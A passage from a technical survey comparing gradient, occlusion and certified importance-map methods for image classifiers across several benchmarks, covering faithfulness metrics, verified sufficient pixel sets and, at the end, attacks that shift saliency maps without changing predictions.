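Neither map contains an error, but each criterion clearly favours one of them. Changing the colour that replaces removed pixels doesn't make μFidelity fair to both methods. When that colour is white, the same occlusion map's score falls from 1 to −0.16, and an occlusion map computed with white scores 1 instead.

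Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive importance method rests on assumptions, and the same is true of every criterion that changes the image. Deletion, insertion and μFidelity assume that a feature's importance is the effect of removing it. Robustness-S assumes that importance is sensitivity to small, deliberate changes, which favours gradients and certified scores. Infidelity can fit either assumption, depending on which changes the tester samples. Replacing the attack in Robustness-S with a verifier would make the result provable, but it would not make the criterion more neutral.

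The randomisation test is the closest to neutral, but only because it requires so little of a method. Tests with planted evidence are also fairly neutral when they only check whether the map finds the right region. They stop being neutral when they need a true importance for each part, because a researcher has to define that importance by removal, slope or worst case.

A good result therefore means more when the criterion changes the input in a different way from the method. It would be impressive if an occlusion map did better than the gradient on Robustness-S, or if a certified map did best on deletion with several fillings. When Greedy-AS does best on Robustness-S, or SHAP with a black baseline does best on deletion to black, the result mostly shows that the optimisation worked.

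## Benchmark comparisons of the three families

Fel and colleagues tested EVA, which uses certified bounds, against ten other importance methods, including gradient saliency and occlusion, on the same images. Other benchmarks cover more kinds of network but compare only gradient and occlusion methods.

### EVA, saliency and occlusion on the same images

Fel and colleagues used a network with five fully connected layers for handwritten digits (over 98% accurate), a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (75% accurate) and VGG-16 for ImageNet. They averaged each score over 500 images. For deletion, insertion and μFidelity, they replaced removed pixels with random values between 0 and 1.

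| Images | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher) | μFidelity (higher) | Robustness-S (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Saliency | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.378 | 0.071 |
| | Occlusion | 0.247 | 0.545 | 0.137 | 0.082 |
| | EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |
| CIFAR-10 | Saliency | 0.171 | 0.172 | near 0 | 0.026 |
| | Occlusion | 0.217 | 0.290 | 0.105 | 0.232 |
| | EVA | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.352 | 0.025 |
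| ImageNet | Saliency | 0.057 | 0.126 | 0.035 | 0.769 |
| | Occlusion | 0.100 | 0.266 | 0.026 | 0.821 |
| | EVA (hybrid) | 0.070 | 0.289 | 0.048 | 0.758 |

EVA has the best or joint-best score of the three in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is deletion on ImageNet, where saliency scores better, as do SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and gradient times input. EVA's ImageNet scores are for its hybrid version, which has no guarantee. RISE scored 0.154 on μFidelity on ImageNet, about three times EVA's score.

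On Robustness-S, EVA and saliency are nearly level on all three datasets. Fel and colleagues give no margins of error. If the CIFAR-10 scores varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.02, an average over 500 images would have a standard error of about 0.001, the same size as the gap between the two methods. The near-tie is unsurprising, since exact EVA scores and gradients rank the pixels of a linear model identically, and that ranking scores well on Robustness-S. Occlusion did much worse on CIFAR-10, where an attack on its top pixels needed a change about nine times as large as for EVA or saliency.

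On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, saliency does better than occlusion on deletion but worse on insertion, probably because their maps differ in level of detail. Saliency scores single pixels, and noise on scattered pixels quickly disrupts a photograph, but restoring scattered pixels doesn't produce anything recognisable. Occlusion scored 49 square patches, and restoring a whole patch can bring back an eye or a wheel. Grad-CAM++, which highlights broad areas by weighting the network's last feature maps with gradients, had the best insertion score on CIFAR-10 (0.326) and the second-worst deletion score (0.270). EVA scored 144 cells, so part of its lead over occlusion may come from its finer grid.

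The random filling may also have helped EVA on the digits. Most of a digit image is black, and random values brighten a black pixel by 0.5 on average. Occlusion used black as its baseline, so it gave every all-black patch a score of zero. EVA let each pixel change by up to 0.5, enough to include that average brightening. The result might differ with black filling, which favours occlusion on digits, but Fel and colleagues report results only for random filling.

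### What certification adds

Unlike saliency and occlusion, EVA measures how much fixing a region reduces the adversarial overlap, and it uses certified bounds to do so. To separate the effects of these two differences, Fel and colleagues built a version without a guarantee, which draws random perturbations from the same ε-ball and takes the largest overlap among them. They also ran EVA on the digits with looser certified bounds.

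| Digits | Average bound on the overlap | Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity | Robustness-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, three bounding methods combined | 1.55 | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |
| EVA, CROWN only | 2.36 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.274 | 0.074 |
| EVA, forward linear relaxation only | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.580 | 0.209 | 0.078 |
| EVA, IBP only | 4.58 | 0.148 | 0.588 | 0.222 | 0.077 |
| EVA by random sampling | none | 0.101 | 0.621 | 0.378 | 0.067 |
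| Saliency | none | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.378 | 0.071 |

With any single bounding method, EVA does worse than plain saliency on every measure except deletion. Random sampling does better than all three of these versions on all four measures. Only the tightest bounds do better than sampling, and even they do slightly worse on Robustness-S. A certified score is therefore not necessarily more faithful than an uncertified one, at least by these measures.

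Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds give higher scores. The combined method and CROWN fit that pattern, but forward relaxation has a much tighter average bound than IBP yet does slightly worse on every measure. This is possible because some of the looseness cancels when EVA subtracts one bound from the other, and the average bound doesn't measure how much cancels.

On CIFAR-10 the results are split:

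| CIFAR-10 | Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity | Robustness-S | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, certified | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.352 | 0.025 | 12.7 |
| EVA by random sampling | 0.184 | 0.270 | 0.397 | 0.022 | 186.6 |

The certified version of EVA does better on deletion and insertion, and the sampled version does better on μFidelity and Robustness-S. Fel and colleagues did not use CROWN for CIFAR-10, so the bounds may have been too loose to show what certification can do. But random noise rarely comes close to the worst case, so the sampled version presumably underestimates the overlap badly, yet it ranks regions about as well as the certified version. Much of EVA's success on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from holding a region fixed while varying the rest of the image, rather than from certification.

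With certified bounds, EVA ran about 15 times as fast as with sampling on CIFAR-10 and about 11 times as fast on the digits, because one bound calculation replaces many forward passes.

A third variant, Greedy-AO, uses attacks to estimate the overlap and selects pixels step by step, as Greedy-AS does. On CIFAR-10 it roughly matched EVA on deletion (0.162) and Robustness-S (0.024), but its μFidelity was only 0.041. Because it changes both the overlap estimate and the pixel selection, its scores are weak evidence about the effect of certification alone. A cleaner test would compute exact overlaps on a network small enough to verify exactly, then compare the resulting map with the certified and sampled ones.

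It is unclear how much faster EVA is than Greedy-AS on ImageNet, because Fel and colleagues give Greedy-AS's time for 100 maps as 18,005 seconds in their main results but 180,056 seconds in their comparison of variants. The hybrid version of EVA took 6,454 seconds, so it was either about 3 or about 28 times as fast. It was still much slower than the older methods, occlusion and saliency, which took 5 seconds and 0.36 seconds for the same job.

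### Gradient against leave-one-out

Hsieh and colleagues compared the plain gradient with leave-one-out, a form of occlusion, neither of which had a certified score. They averaged results over 100 images per dataset, using a convolutional network for digits and a ResNet for ImageNet. Leave-one-out replaced pixels with zero, while the deletion and insertion tests in this table used random values.

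| | Digits: gradient | Digits: leave-one-out | Digits: random ranking | ImageNet: gradient | ImageNet: leave-one-out | ImageNet: random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness-S, top pixels (lower is better) | 91.7 | 104.4 | 193.8 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 56.1 |
| Robustness-S, remaining pixels (higher) | 88.0 | 74.1 | 64.4 | 27.1 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Deletion (lower) | 153.6 | 274.8 | 312.1 | 276.8 | 290.1 | 314.8 |
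| Insertion (higher) | 174.2 | 122.0 | 51.7 | 86.2 | 63.9 | 31.7 |

The gradient does best in all eight comparisons. On ImageNet, the pixels that leave-one-out ranked highest were slightly harder to attack than randomly chosen ones. But none of these tests suits leave-one-out, because Robustness-S measures sensitivity and the random filling doesn't match leave-one-out's baseline of zero.

When the filling matches, leave-one-out wins on the digits. That advantage disappeared quickly when Hsieh and colleagues tried intermediate greys. With a filling of 0.25, leave-one-out still led on insertion (453 against 294) but trailed on deletion (205 against 162). With 0.5, it trailed on both.

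On ImageNet with fixed colours, by contrast, leave-one-out was better at deletion and the gradient at insertion for all five fillings from black to white. Fel and colleagues found the opposite split on ImageNet with random filling. The two studies used different networks, occlusion settings and fillings, and Hsieh and colleagues stopped their curves at 45% of the pixels, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible. On a text classifier, where the features are words, leave-one-out beat the gradient on both deletion and insertion, even with random filling.

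The two benchmarks also give contradictory results for Greedy-AS. On digits with random filling, it had the best deletion and insertion scores of the nine rankings that Hsieh and colleagues tested, but the worst of the nine methods that Fel and colleagues tested. Fel and colleagues used a different network and a version of Greedy-AS that needs less computation, with 1,000 sampled groups per step instead of 5,000 and 10% of the pixels added at a time instead of 5%. Each group found that its own method did best. This is a reason to give more weight to comparisons by people who invented neither method, though it doesn't imply bad faith.

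### Vision transformers and other newer networks

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 existing methods on eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The networks were a ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers or related designs, which differ in how information from one part of the image reaches another.

Nishankar and colleagues' first faithfulness measure, faithfulness correlation, works like μFidelity and did not distinguish the methods. Every average was between −0.07 and 0.09, while scores for individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. The settings probably explain much of this. Each trial changed 224 features, less than half a percent of the image, whereas Fel and colleagues replaced 20% of the pixels. Changing so few scattered pixels may hardly affect the output, so the correlation would have little to measure. Nishankar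 and colleagues used their software's default subset size and caution that their conclusion applies only to that configuration.

Their second measure, the faithfulness estimate, removes 448 features at a time and correlates their importance with the change in output:

| Network | Saliency | Occlusion | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.170 |
| ViT-B/16 (an early vision transformer) | −0.050 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
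| Swin-B | 0.159 | −0.045 | 0.027 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.228 | 0.008 | −0.009 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.307 | 0.153 | 0.065 |
| MobileViT | 0.044 | −0.014 | 0.134 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.114 | 0.234 | 0.243 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.156 | 0.057 | 0.151 |

Saliency beats occlusion on five of the eight networks and RISE on four, so neither family is consistently ahead. The overall differences between methods narrowly missed statistical significance after Nishankar and colleagues corrected for testing five measures. They also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, which puts occlusion at a disadvantage because a region whose removal raises the output then counts as important, although removing an important region is supposed to lower the output.

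Nishankar and colleagues checked whether each map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object, and occlusion beat saliency on all eight networks. This is an easy test of plausibility, since a random pixel passes about 60% of the time. The methods' rankings on this test correlated at only 0.35 on average between networks. A benchmark on a ResNet, or on the small networks for which certified bounds are practical, is therefore weak evidence about which method to use on a modern transformer.

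Removal methods designed for vision transformers do better. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) compared three of them with integrated gradients on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They averaged deletion and insertion scores over black, average-colour and blurred fillings, so the result depends less on any one filling. Of the three removal methods, ViT-CX scores groups of patches by their effect on the output, TIS leaves sets of patches out of the transformer's input altogether, and MDA searches for the patch order that scores best on the test itself.

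| Method | ViT-B/16: deletion | ViT-B/16: insertion | ViT-B/32: deletion | ViT-B/32: insertion | Seconds per map (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.190 | 0.554 | 0.25 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.198 | 0.560 | 0.86 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.170 | 0.609 | 1.17 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.197 | 0.594 | 13.65 |

TIS beats integrated gradients in every comparison, and it also beats MDA, although MDA optimises the test scores directly. TIS needs no baseline colour to build its map, so its success can't come from filling removed pixels the same way the test does. The other two removal methods score worse than integrated gradients on deletion for ViT-B/32. That network divides the image into only 49 patches, against 196 for ViT-B/16, so maps made of whole patches are coarser. The comparison doesn't include the plain gradient.

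Schinagl and colleagues also trained a separate network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. With three steps of fine-tuning per image, it reached a deletion score of 0.122 and an insertion score of 0.649 on ViT-B/16, the best in the comparison. TIS still did better on two measures that the network was not trained to optimize, both based on how the class score changes when the map dims the unimportant parts of the image.

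Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, studied segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel instead of one class to the whole image. Removing regions on a 14 by 14 grid gave the best deletion scores, while gradient-based maps were faster and more stable. On insertion the order reversed:

| Insertion gain (higher is better) | SBD images | Pascal VOC images |
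|---|---|---|
| Gradients averaged over each feature map | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Gradients kept separate at each position | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| Region removal | 0.097 | 0.031 |

Sakib and colleagues attribute this to insertion's tendency to score broad maps higher. The same tendency could explain why occlusion beat saliency on insertion in the EVA benchmark, where the occlusion map was broader. If so, an insertion score partly measures how spread out a map is, whichever family it comes from.

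### How far the maps disagree

A benchmark can rate two methods equally even if their maps highlight different pixels. Krishna, Han and colleagues measured this disagreement directly in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but nearly all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable.

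From these answers Krishna and colleagues derived six measures. The simplest is top-k overlap, which they call feature agreement:

overlap = (number of features in the top k of both maps) / k.

Stricter versions also require a shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The other two measures compare whole rankings, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs that have the same order in both maps.

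In the three-pixel linear model, gradient size and occlusion to black rank the pixels in opposite orders, although both maps are exact. Their rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible, and the overlap between their top k pixels is 0 for k = 1 and ½ for k = 2.

For images, Krishna and colleagues explained a ResNet-18's predictions using hand-drawn object outlines as regions. LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear model, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a top-k overlap of 0.95. This agreement is weak evidence that either method is right, because they differ mainly in how they weight the masks. A photograph also has few of these regions, which inflates the overlap. With five regions and k = 3, two random rankings share 60% of their top regions on average.

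Gradient methods barely agreed when compared pixel by pixel. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and other pairs had similarly low correlations. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on whether the features are pixels or regions. The instability of ordinary gradients under noise probably contributes too.

They did not compare gradient maps with removal maps on images, because the gradient maps scored pixels and the removal maps scored regions. Their results on COMPAS, a dataset with seven facts about each criminal defendant, suggest that a method's family is not the main source of disagreement. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, although all four are gradient methods. The first pair measures how sensitive the output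 is to each feature, while the second estimates how much each feature contributed to it.

Later work gives no simple rule for predicting which methods will disagree. On text and tabular data, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found no pair of methods that disagreed strongly across all tasks and measures. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanations of them agree. This makes the explanations easier to use together, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model. *CASE* (2025) uses top-k overlap to compare one method's maps for a network's two most likely classes. Here, high overlap is a bad sign because it suggests that the maps don't depend on the class. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) correlates one summary value per medical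 finding instead of comparing whole maps, which avoids the mismatch between pixels and regions.

None of these disagreement studies measures how closely a certified map matches a gradient or occlusion map, and the newer benchmarks omit certified scores. Schinagl and colleagues mention EVA among the removal methods but don't test it. The benchmarks also omit the single-pixel bounds of VeriX+ and FaVeX, because their developers judge them by the size of the certified sufficient sets they lead to. The answer is known from theory only for very small radii, where an exact single-pixel bound ranks pixels as the gradient does. At the radius of 0.5 that Fel and colleagues used, EVA nearly tied with saliency on Robustness-S, which could come from similar maps or from quite different sets of pixels that are equally easy to attack. Anyone who can run EVA could compute the rank correlation between its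 map and the saliency map, which would help to settle this.

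## Certified sufficient pixel sets as a test of rankings

A verifier can also test an importance ranking from another method by using the ranking to build a certified sufficient set of pixels. If the pixels in this set keep their original values, the prediction provably stays the same however the other pixels change within ε. A better ranking should lead to a smaller set.

### Minimal and smallest sets

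A set S of pixels is sufficient if

m(x′) > 0 for every image x′ that matches x on S and differs from it by at most ε at every other pixel.

The set of all pixels is always sufficient, so only small sets are informative. If the whole image can vary by ε without changing the prediction, even the empty set is sufficient, and a larger ε is needed to learn anything.

This test fixes the size of the change and measures the number of pixels, the reverse of Robustness-S. The insertion score also favours small sets, but it fills the other pixels in only one way.

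A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one of its pixels would break the guarantee. It is a smallest set if no other sufficient set has fewer pixels. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog if the face is visible, or if both ears and the tail are visible, and ε is large enough to hide any of these parts. The face alone is a smallest sufficient set. The two ears and the tail are also a minimal set, because a perturbation could hide the face along with whichever part was dropped, but this set is three times as large.

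For an ordinary network, a program can find a minimal set with one verifier query per pixel, provided the verifier always returns an answer. Finding a smallest set can take exponentially many queries.

### Freeing one pixel at a time

*VeriX* builds a minimal set by deletion. Every pixel starts out fixed, and the algorithm then visits them one by one:

1. Take the least important pixel that it has not yet visited.
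2. Ask the verifier whether the prediction can change when this pixel and all the pixels freed so far vary by up to ε together.
3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, free the pixel for the rest of the run.
4. Otherwise, keep the pixel fixed and add it to the sufficient set.
5. Repeat until no pixels are left.

In an example with nine pixels, visited in numerical order, the verifier certifies that pixels 1, 2 and 3 can vary together without changing the prediction. When pixel 4 varies too, the verifier finds an image with a different prediction, so pixel 4 stays fixed. The same happens with pixel 5. Pixels 6, 7 and 9 can vary along with the first three, but pixel 8 cannot. The sufficient set is therefore pixels 4, 5 and 8. For each of these, the verifier has also produced a counterfactual, a nearby image that the network classifies differently.

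Any visiting order, even a random one, gives a sufficient set, but the order affects the set's size. In the dog example, if the face is visited first, it is freed, and both ears and the tail must then stay fixed. If the face is visited last, only the face stays fixed. The test is coarse, however, because when all the pixels that end up free come before all those that end up fixed, reversing the order within either group gives the same set.

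*VeriX* orders pixels by occlusion-style scores, which it computes by setting pixels to 0 for traffic signs and reversing black and white for handwritten digits. Compared with a random order, this reduced the average set size for digits from 294 to 181 of the 784 pixels, with ε at 5% of the pixel range. For traffic signs, with ε at 0.5%, the average fell only from 384 to 357.

Set size also depends on the verifier, because a pixel stays in the set whenever the verifier cannot decide. When *VeriX* used a faster verifier that relies on linear relaxation alone, the digit sets grew to 331 pixels with the occlusion order and 467 with the random one. The occlusion order with this weaker verifier thus gave larger sets than the random order with the stronger one. Set size depends on the images too. In a later test, Wu and colleagues found that sets averaged 177 pixels for digits that a network classified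 correctly and 399 for those it got wrong. Set sizes therefore compare rankings fairly only when the network, images, ε, verifier and time limit are all the same.

### Occlusion against single-pixel bounds

Wu and colleagues made such a comparison between the occlusion order and the single-pixel bounds of VeriX+. They averaged the set sizes over the first 100 test images in each dataset, leaving out images with an empty set. The networks were very small, with only 20 hidden units in the fully connected ones. These are the average numbers of pixels:

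| Network | Occlusion-style order | Single-pixel bound order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 186.7 | 179.5 | 4% |
| Digits, convolutional | 105.7 | 100.8 | 5% |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529.4 | 333.6 | 37% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569.0 | 355.8 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 465.8 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 553.5 | 17% |

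The certified order gives smaller sets for all six networks. This helps anyone who wants small sets, but it is weaker evidence that certified scores are more faithful, because the score and the test use the same ε. For traffic signs and CIFAR-10, ε was 1% of the pixel range, whereas occlusion may turn a white pixel black, a change 100 times as large.

In the three-pixel linear model, the ranking affects the size of the sufficient set. The margin is 1 and the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, so with ε = 0.45 the three pixels can lower the margin by 0.9, 0.45 and 0.225. The certified order frees pixel 3 and then pixel 2, for a total loss of 0.675, and keeps only pixel 1 fixed. Occlusion to black gives pixel 1 a score of zero because that pixel is already black. Ranking by the size of the score therefore frees pixel 1 first, which uses up 0.9 of the margin, so pixels 2 and 3 must both stay fixed.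 Both sets are minimal, but the second is twice as large, even though the occlusion map is accurate.

A fairer test would use an ε large enough to include the values that occlusion substitutes for the original pixels. *VeriX* shows how the set for one digit changes as ε falls from 100% of the pixel range to 5%, but it does not compare visiting orders at the larger radii.

The certified order may have helped so little on digits because of how occlusion replaces their pixels. In a linear model, reversing a fully black or white pixel changes the logit by the pixel's full weight, so reversal ranks such pixels the same way the certified score does. Setting a pixel to 0 changes the logit by the weight times the pixel's brightness, which can produce a very different order. This explanation would fit the results if Wu and colleagues reversed digits and zeroed the other images. They suggest instead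 that the digit sets were already close to the smallest possible. Neither explanation can be complete, because De Palma and colleagues found that the same change of order reduced the sets by 13% to 22% on four other digit networks, using larger radii.

The sign of the occlusion score could also affect the comparison. If setting a pixel to 0 raises the logit sharply, an order from the lowest signed score to the highest visits that pixel early, even though a small change in the other direction may lower the logit just as sharply. *VeriX* does not specify whether its ranking ignores the sign. If the ranking uses the sign, part of the certified order's lead comes from checking both directions rather than from certification.

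A better search can partly make up for a poor ranking. Wu and colleagues also tried QuickXplain, an older algorithm that splits the list of pixels in half and can free the second half before the first. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, it reduced the sets from 529 to 485 pixels with the occlusion order, but hardly changed them with the certified order (333.6 to 333.4). Their main search method frees a run of consecutive pixels with a single query where possible. This saves time but produces the same set as visiting the pixels one by one.

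### When the verifier gives up

For large networks the verifier often runs out of time, and plain deletion treats those pixels as if they had been shown to matter. FaVeX divides the pixels into three groups instead:

- Invariants are the free pixels, which provably cannot change the prediction by varying together.
- Counterfactuals are pixels for which the verifier found a change of prediction.
- Unknowns are pixels on which the verifier gave up.

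Fixing the counterfactuals and unknowns together provably preserves the prediction. During the search, however, FaVeX lets the unknowns go on varying, whereas plain deletion fixes them. De Palma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network that classifies tumours from nine measurements:

| Measurement visited | Plain deletion | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | free | invariant |
| 6 | prediction changes, so fixed | counterfactual |
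| 7 | verifier gives up, so fixed | unknown |
| 8 | free | counterfactual |
| 9 | verifier gives up, so fixed | counterfactual |

Letting measurement 7 vary makes it easier to find changes of prediction for measurements 8 and 9. The final set has four members instead of three, but the verifier finds a concrete counterexample for three of them instead of one.

The drawback is that FaVeX can rarely free another pixel after the first unknown. To do so, the verifier would have to prove that the prediction stays the same when the free pixels, the unknown pixel and the new pixel can all change together, which is a stronger claim than the one it has just failed to prove. This made little difference in practice, as the FaVeX sets on the larger networks were less than 3% larger than those from plain deletion.

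The verifier never proved that the invariants and unknowns cannot flip the prediction by themselves, so a change attributed to a counterfactual pixel may have been possible without it. De Palma and colleagues therefore go somewhat too far in regarding the counterfactuals as clearly decisive for the prediction and the unknowns as less important. The split between counterfactuals and unknowns also depends on the order in which pixels are visited. On one CIFAR-10 network, the VeriX+ order gave 262 counterfactuals and 207 unknowns, while a FaVeX order gave 210 and 252, with nearly the same total.

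### How far the method scales

Earlier systems could find provably minimal sets for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs. De Palma and colleagues ran FaVeX on a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. For digits, the average set had 457 of the 784 pixels, of which 207 were counterfactuals and 249 unknowns. Each image took about 74 minutes. With plain deletion, each took about four hours and the verifier found no counterfactuals. On CIFAR-10, FaVeX took nearly two hours per image.

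These results are averages over three images per dataset, and the network had been trained to make verification easier. The digit sets are also not provably minimal, because 249 pixels were left unresolved.

Much of the speed comes from reusing work between queries, since each query usually adds only one pixel to the previous query. FaVeX starts its search for a counterfactual from the image that came closest to changing the prediction in the previous query, and varies only the new pixel. It can also reuse the cases into which the verifier split the problem, each with particular ReLUs fixed on or off. Reusing these cases helped on small networks but not on large ones. For traffic signs and a network with 100 hidden units, the average time fell from 477 seconds with VeriX+'s search method to 30 seconds with FaVeX.

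De Palma and colleagues also compared their four visiting orders on networks other than the 100-unit one, with the average results below. The small convolutional network has about 25,000 ReLUs and the large one about 230,000.

| Images and network | Occlusion-style | VeriX+ (predicted logit) | FaVeX with IBP (margin) | FaVeX with α-CROWN (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 20 hidden units | 91 | 72 | 71 | 80 |
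| Digits, small convolutional | 283 | 247 | 255 | 290 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 547 | 429 | 457 | 552 |
| Traffic signs, 20 hidden units | 737 | 357 | 356 | 352 |
| Traffic signs, 100 hidden units | 852 | 290 | 287 | 287 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 766 | 469 | 466 | 462 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 945 | 736 | 729 | 733 |

Including the two earlier results, the VeriX+ order and the IBP order beat occlusion in all nine comparisons. On colour images, the choice of bound mattered much less than whether a bound or occlusion was used. On digits, α-CROWN gave larger sets than IBP for all four networks and larger sets than occlusion for three. Its poor result on the 100-unit network was therefore not an isolated case, and a tighter single-pixel bound does not reliably give a better order for freeing pixels together.

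The occlusion order did so badly on traffic signs that a random order might have done better. Neither VeriX+ nor FaVeX includes a random order, so their results don't settle this.

### The missing gradient order

VeriX, VeriX+ and FaVeX do not test a gradient order, so none compares all three kinds of score. The gradient is likely to do well because its ranking matches that of exact single-pixel bounds when ε is very small. An ε of 1% may be small enough for the two rankings to be nearly identical.

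If so, ordering pixels by gradient would give sets about as small as those of VeriX+, and would need one backward pass instead of a separate bound for each pixel. Much larger sets would be evidence that the bounds reflect effects within ε that the slope at the original image does not. The experiment would only require changing the order in which the existing software visits pixels.

EVA should also be tested as a visiting order. In the example where the classifier needs either the face or both ears and the tail, hiding any one part does not change the prediction, so occlusion and exact single-pixel bounds cannot distinguish the parts. EVA gives a positive score only to the face, because the face is the only part that, when fixed alone, keeps the prediction unchanged while everything else varies. Its order would therefore lead to the smallest set. But this test would again match the method,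 since EVA and sufficient sets both fix some pixels and let the rest vary.

### Smaller sets after adversarial training

Wu and colleagues compared two digit networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. For correctly classified digits, with ε at 5%, the sets averaged 177 pixels for the ordinary network and 128 for the adversarially trained one. For digits that an attack had altered but the networks still classified correctly, the averages were 466 and 299.

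The averages leave out images with an empty set, which understates the difference between the two networks. On the unaltered digits, the whole image could vary without changing the prediction for 4% of images with the ordinary network and 52% with the adversarially trained one. Counting these empty sets as zero pixels changes the averages to about 170 and 61.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained network needs to use fewer pixels, and Liu and colleagues inferred something similar from their boxes. The smaller sufficient sets are clear evidence that the network tolerates more change, but weaker evidence that it uses fewer pixels. Suppose all the weights of the three-pixel linear model were halved while its margin stayed at 1. With ε = 0.45, changing all three pixels could lower the margin by at most 0.79, so the sufficient set would shrink from one pixel to none. Yet the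 model would still rely on the three pixels in the same proportions.

### When an order provably gives the smallest set

Bassan and colleagues prove that visiting features in the order given by their certified single-feature scores is optimal for their additive models, in which each feature has its own small network. To see why in the two-class case, let dₖ be the largest amount by which changing feature k alone, within ε, can lower the margin. These losses add up, so the prediction is safe as long as the sum of dₖ over the free features is less than the margin.

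1. Suppose a sufficient set contains feature i but not feature j, and dⱼ is larger than dᵢ. Swapping them frees i instead of j, which lowers the total possible loss, so the new set is also sufficient.
2. Repeating such swaps turns any smallest set into one that contains the features with the largest values of dₖ.
3. Deletion in order of increasing dₖ finds this set, because it frees the least harmful features first and so frees as many as possible.

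Once one feature fails the check in this order, all later ones fail too, so a program can find the cut-off by binary search. With 784 features, that would take about ten queries to the full model instead of 784, plus the work of certifying the order.

On two of three tabular datasets, the certified order gave much smaller sets than a sensitivity order from earlier work. The sets averaged 4.0 features against 16.3 for breast cancer diagnoses, and 5.6 against 9.5 for home-loan applications. On credit-card data the two orders were almost equal, at 3.76 and 3.82.

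Bassan and colleagues also replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per feature. The resulting sets were even smaller, but on the two financial datasets only 31% and 25% of them were sufficient. A small set is therefore evidence for a ranking only if a verifier has confirmed that the set is sufficient.

The proof fails when features interact. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies additive models whose parts may each depend on several features. It proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is as hard for these models as for unrestricted networks, even if the number of features per part has a small fixed limit. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always find that set with a number of verifier queries polynomial in the problem's size. Deletion needs only one query per feature, so no ranking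 that is practical to compute, whether from gradients, occlusion or certified bounds, can always lead deletion to the smallest set.

Refaeli and colleagues tested models with interactions between pairs of features on nine tabular datasets. On four of the datasets, visiting features in order of sensitivity gave larger sets than using a fixed default order. On the Adult dataset, for example, the sets contained 53% of the features with the sensitivity order and 45% with the default order.

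They then restricted the interactions to small separate groups of features, which makes it practical to compute the smallest set. On a German credit dataset, the smallest sets averaged 31% of the features, compared with 55% for deletion by sensitivity and 66% for deletion in the default order. For home-loan applications, the smallest sets averaged 21%, compared with 62% by sensitivity and 55% in the default order. On other datasets, such as California house prices, deletion came very close to the smallest set. Some of the excess may come from unfinished searches. Deletion on the home-loan data averaged 50 to 54 minutes per input, which suggests that many runs reached a one-hour limit.

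## Guarantees about the importance map itself

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) shows that a change too small to see can rearrange an image's importance map without changing the prediction. In one example, a network labels a photograph of a trailer truck correctly before and after the change, but the bright area of the map moves from the truck to a cloud above it.

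A certificate for the prediction doesn't guarantee that the map is stable. EVA, VeriX+ and FaVeX compute importance scores from proven bounds on the network's output. Other researchers take an existing map and prove bounds on how much it can change.

The guarantees for a network's prediction and for its importance map can differ greatly. Suppose the margin is max(x₁, x₂) − 0.2 and the image is (0.51, 0.50). The margin is 0.31, so the prediction is safe as long as neither pixel changes by 0.31 or more. The gradient map is (1, 0). If pixel 1 darkens and pixel 2 brightens by just over 0.005 each, pixel 2 becomes larger and the map switches to (0, 1), so the map's safe radius is about a sixtieth of the prediction's. In a linear model, by contrast, the gradient map never changes, however close the image is to the decision boundary.

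### Attacks on importance maps

Ghorbani and colleagues look for a perturbation δ that will

maximise D(s(x), s(x + δ))

subject to |δₖ| ≤ ε for every pixel value k and an unchanged prediction,

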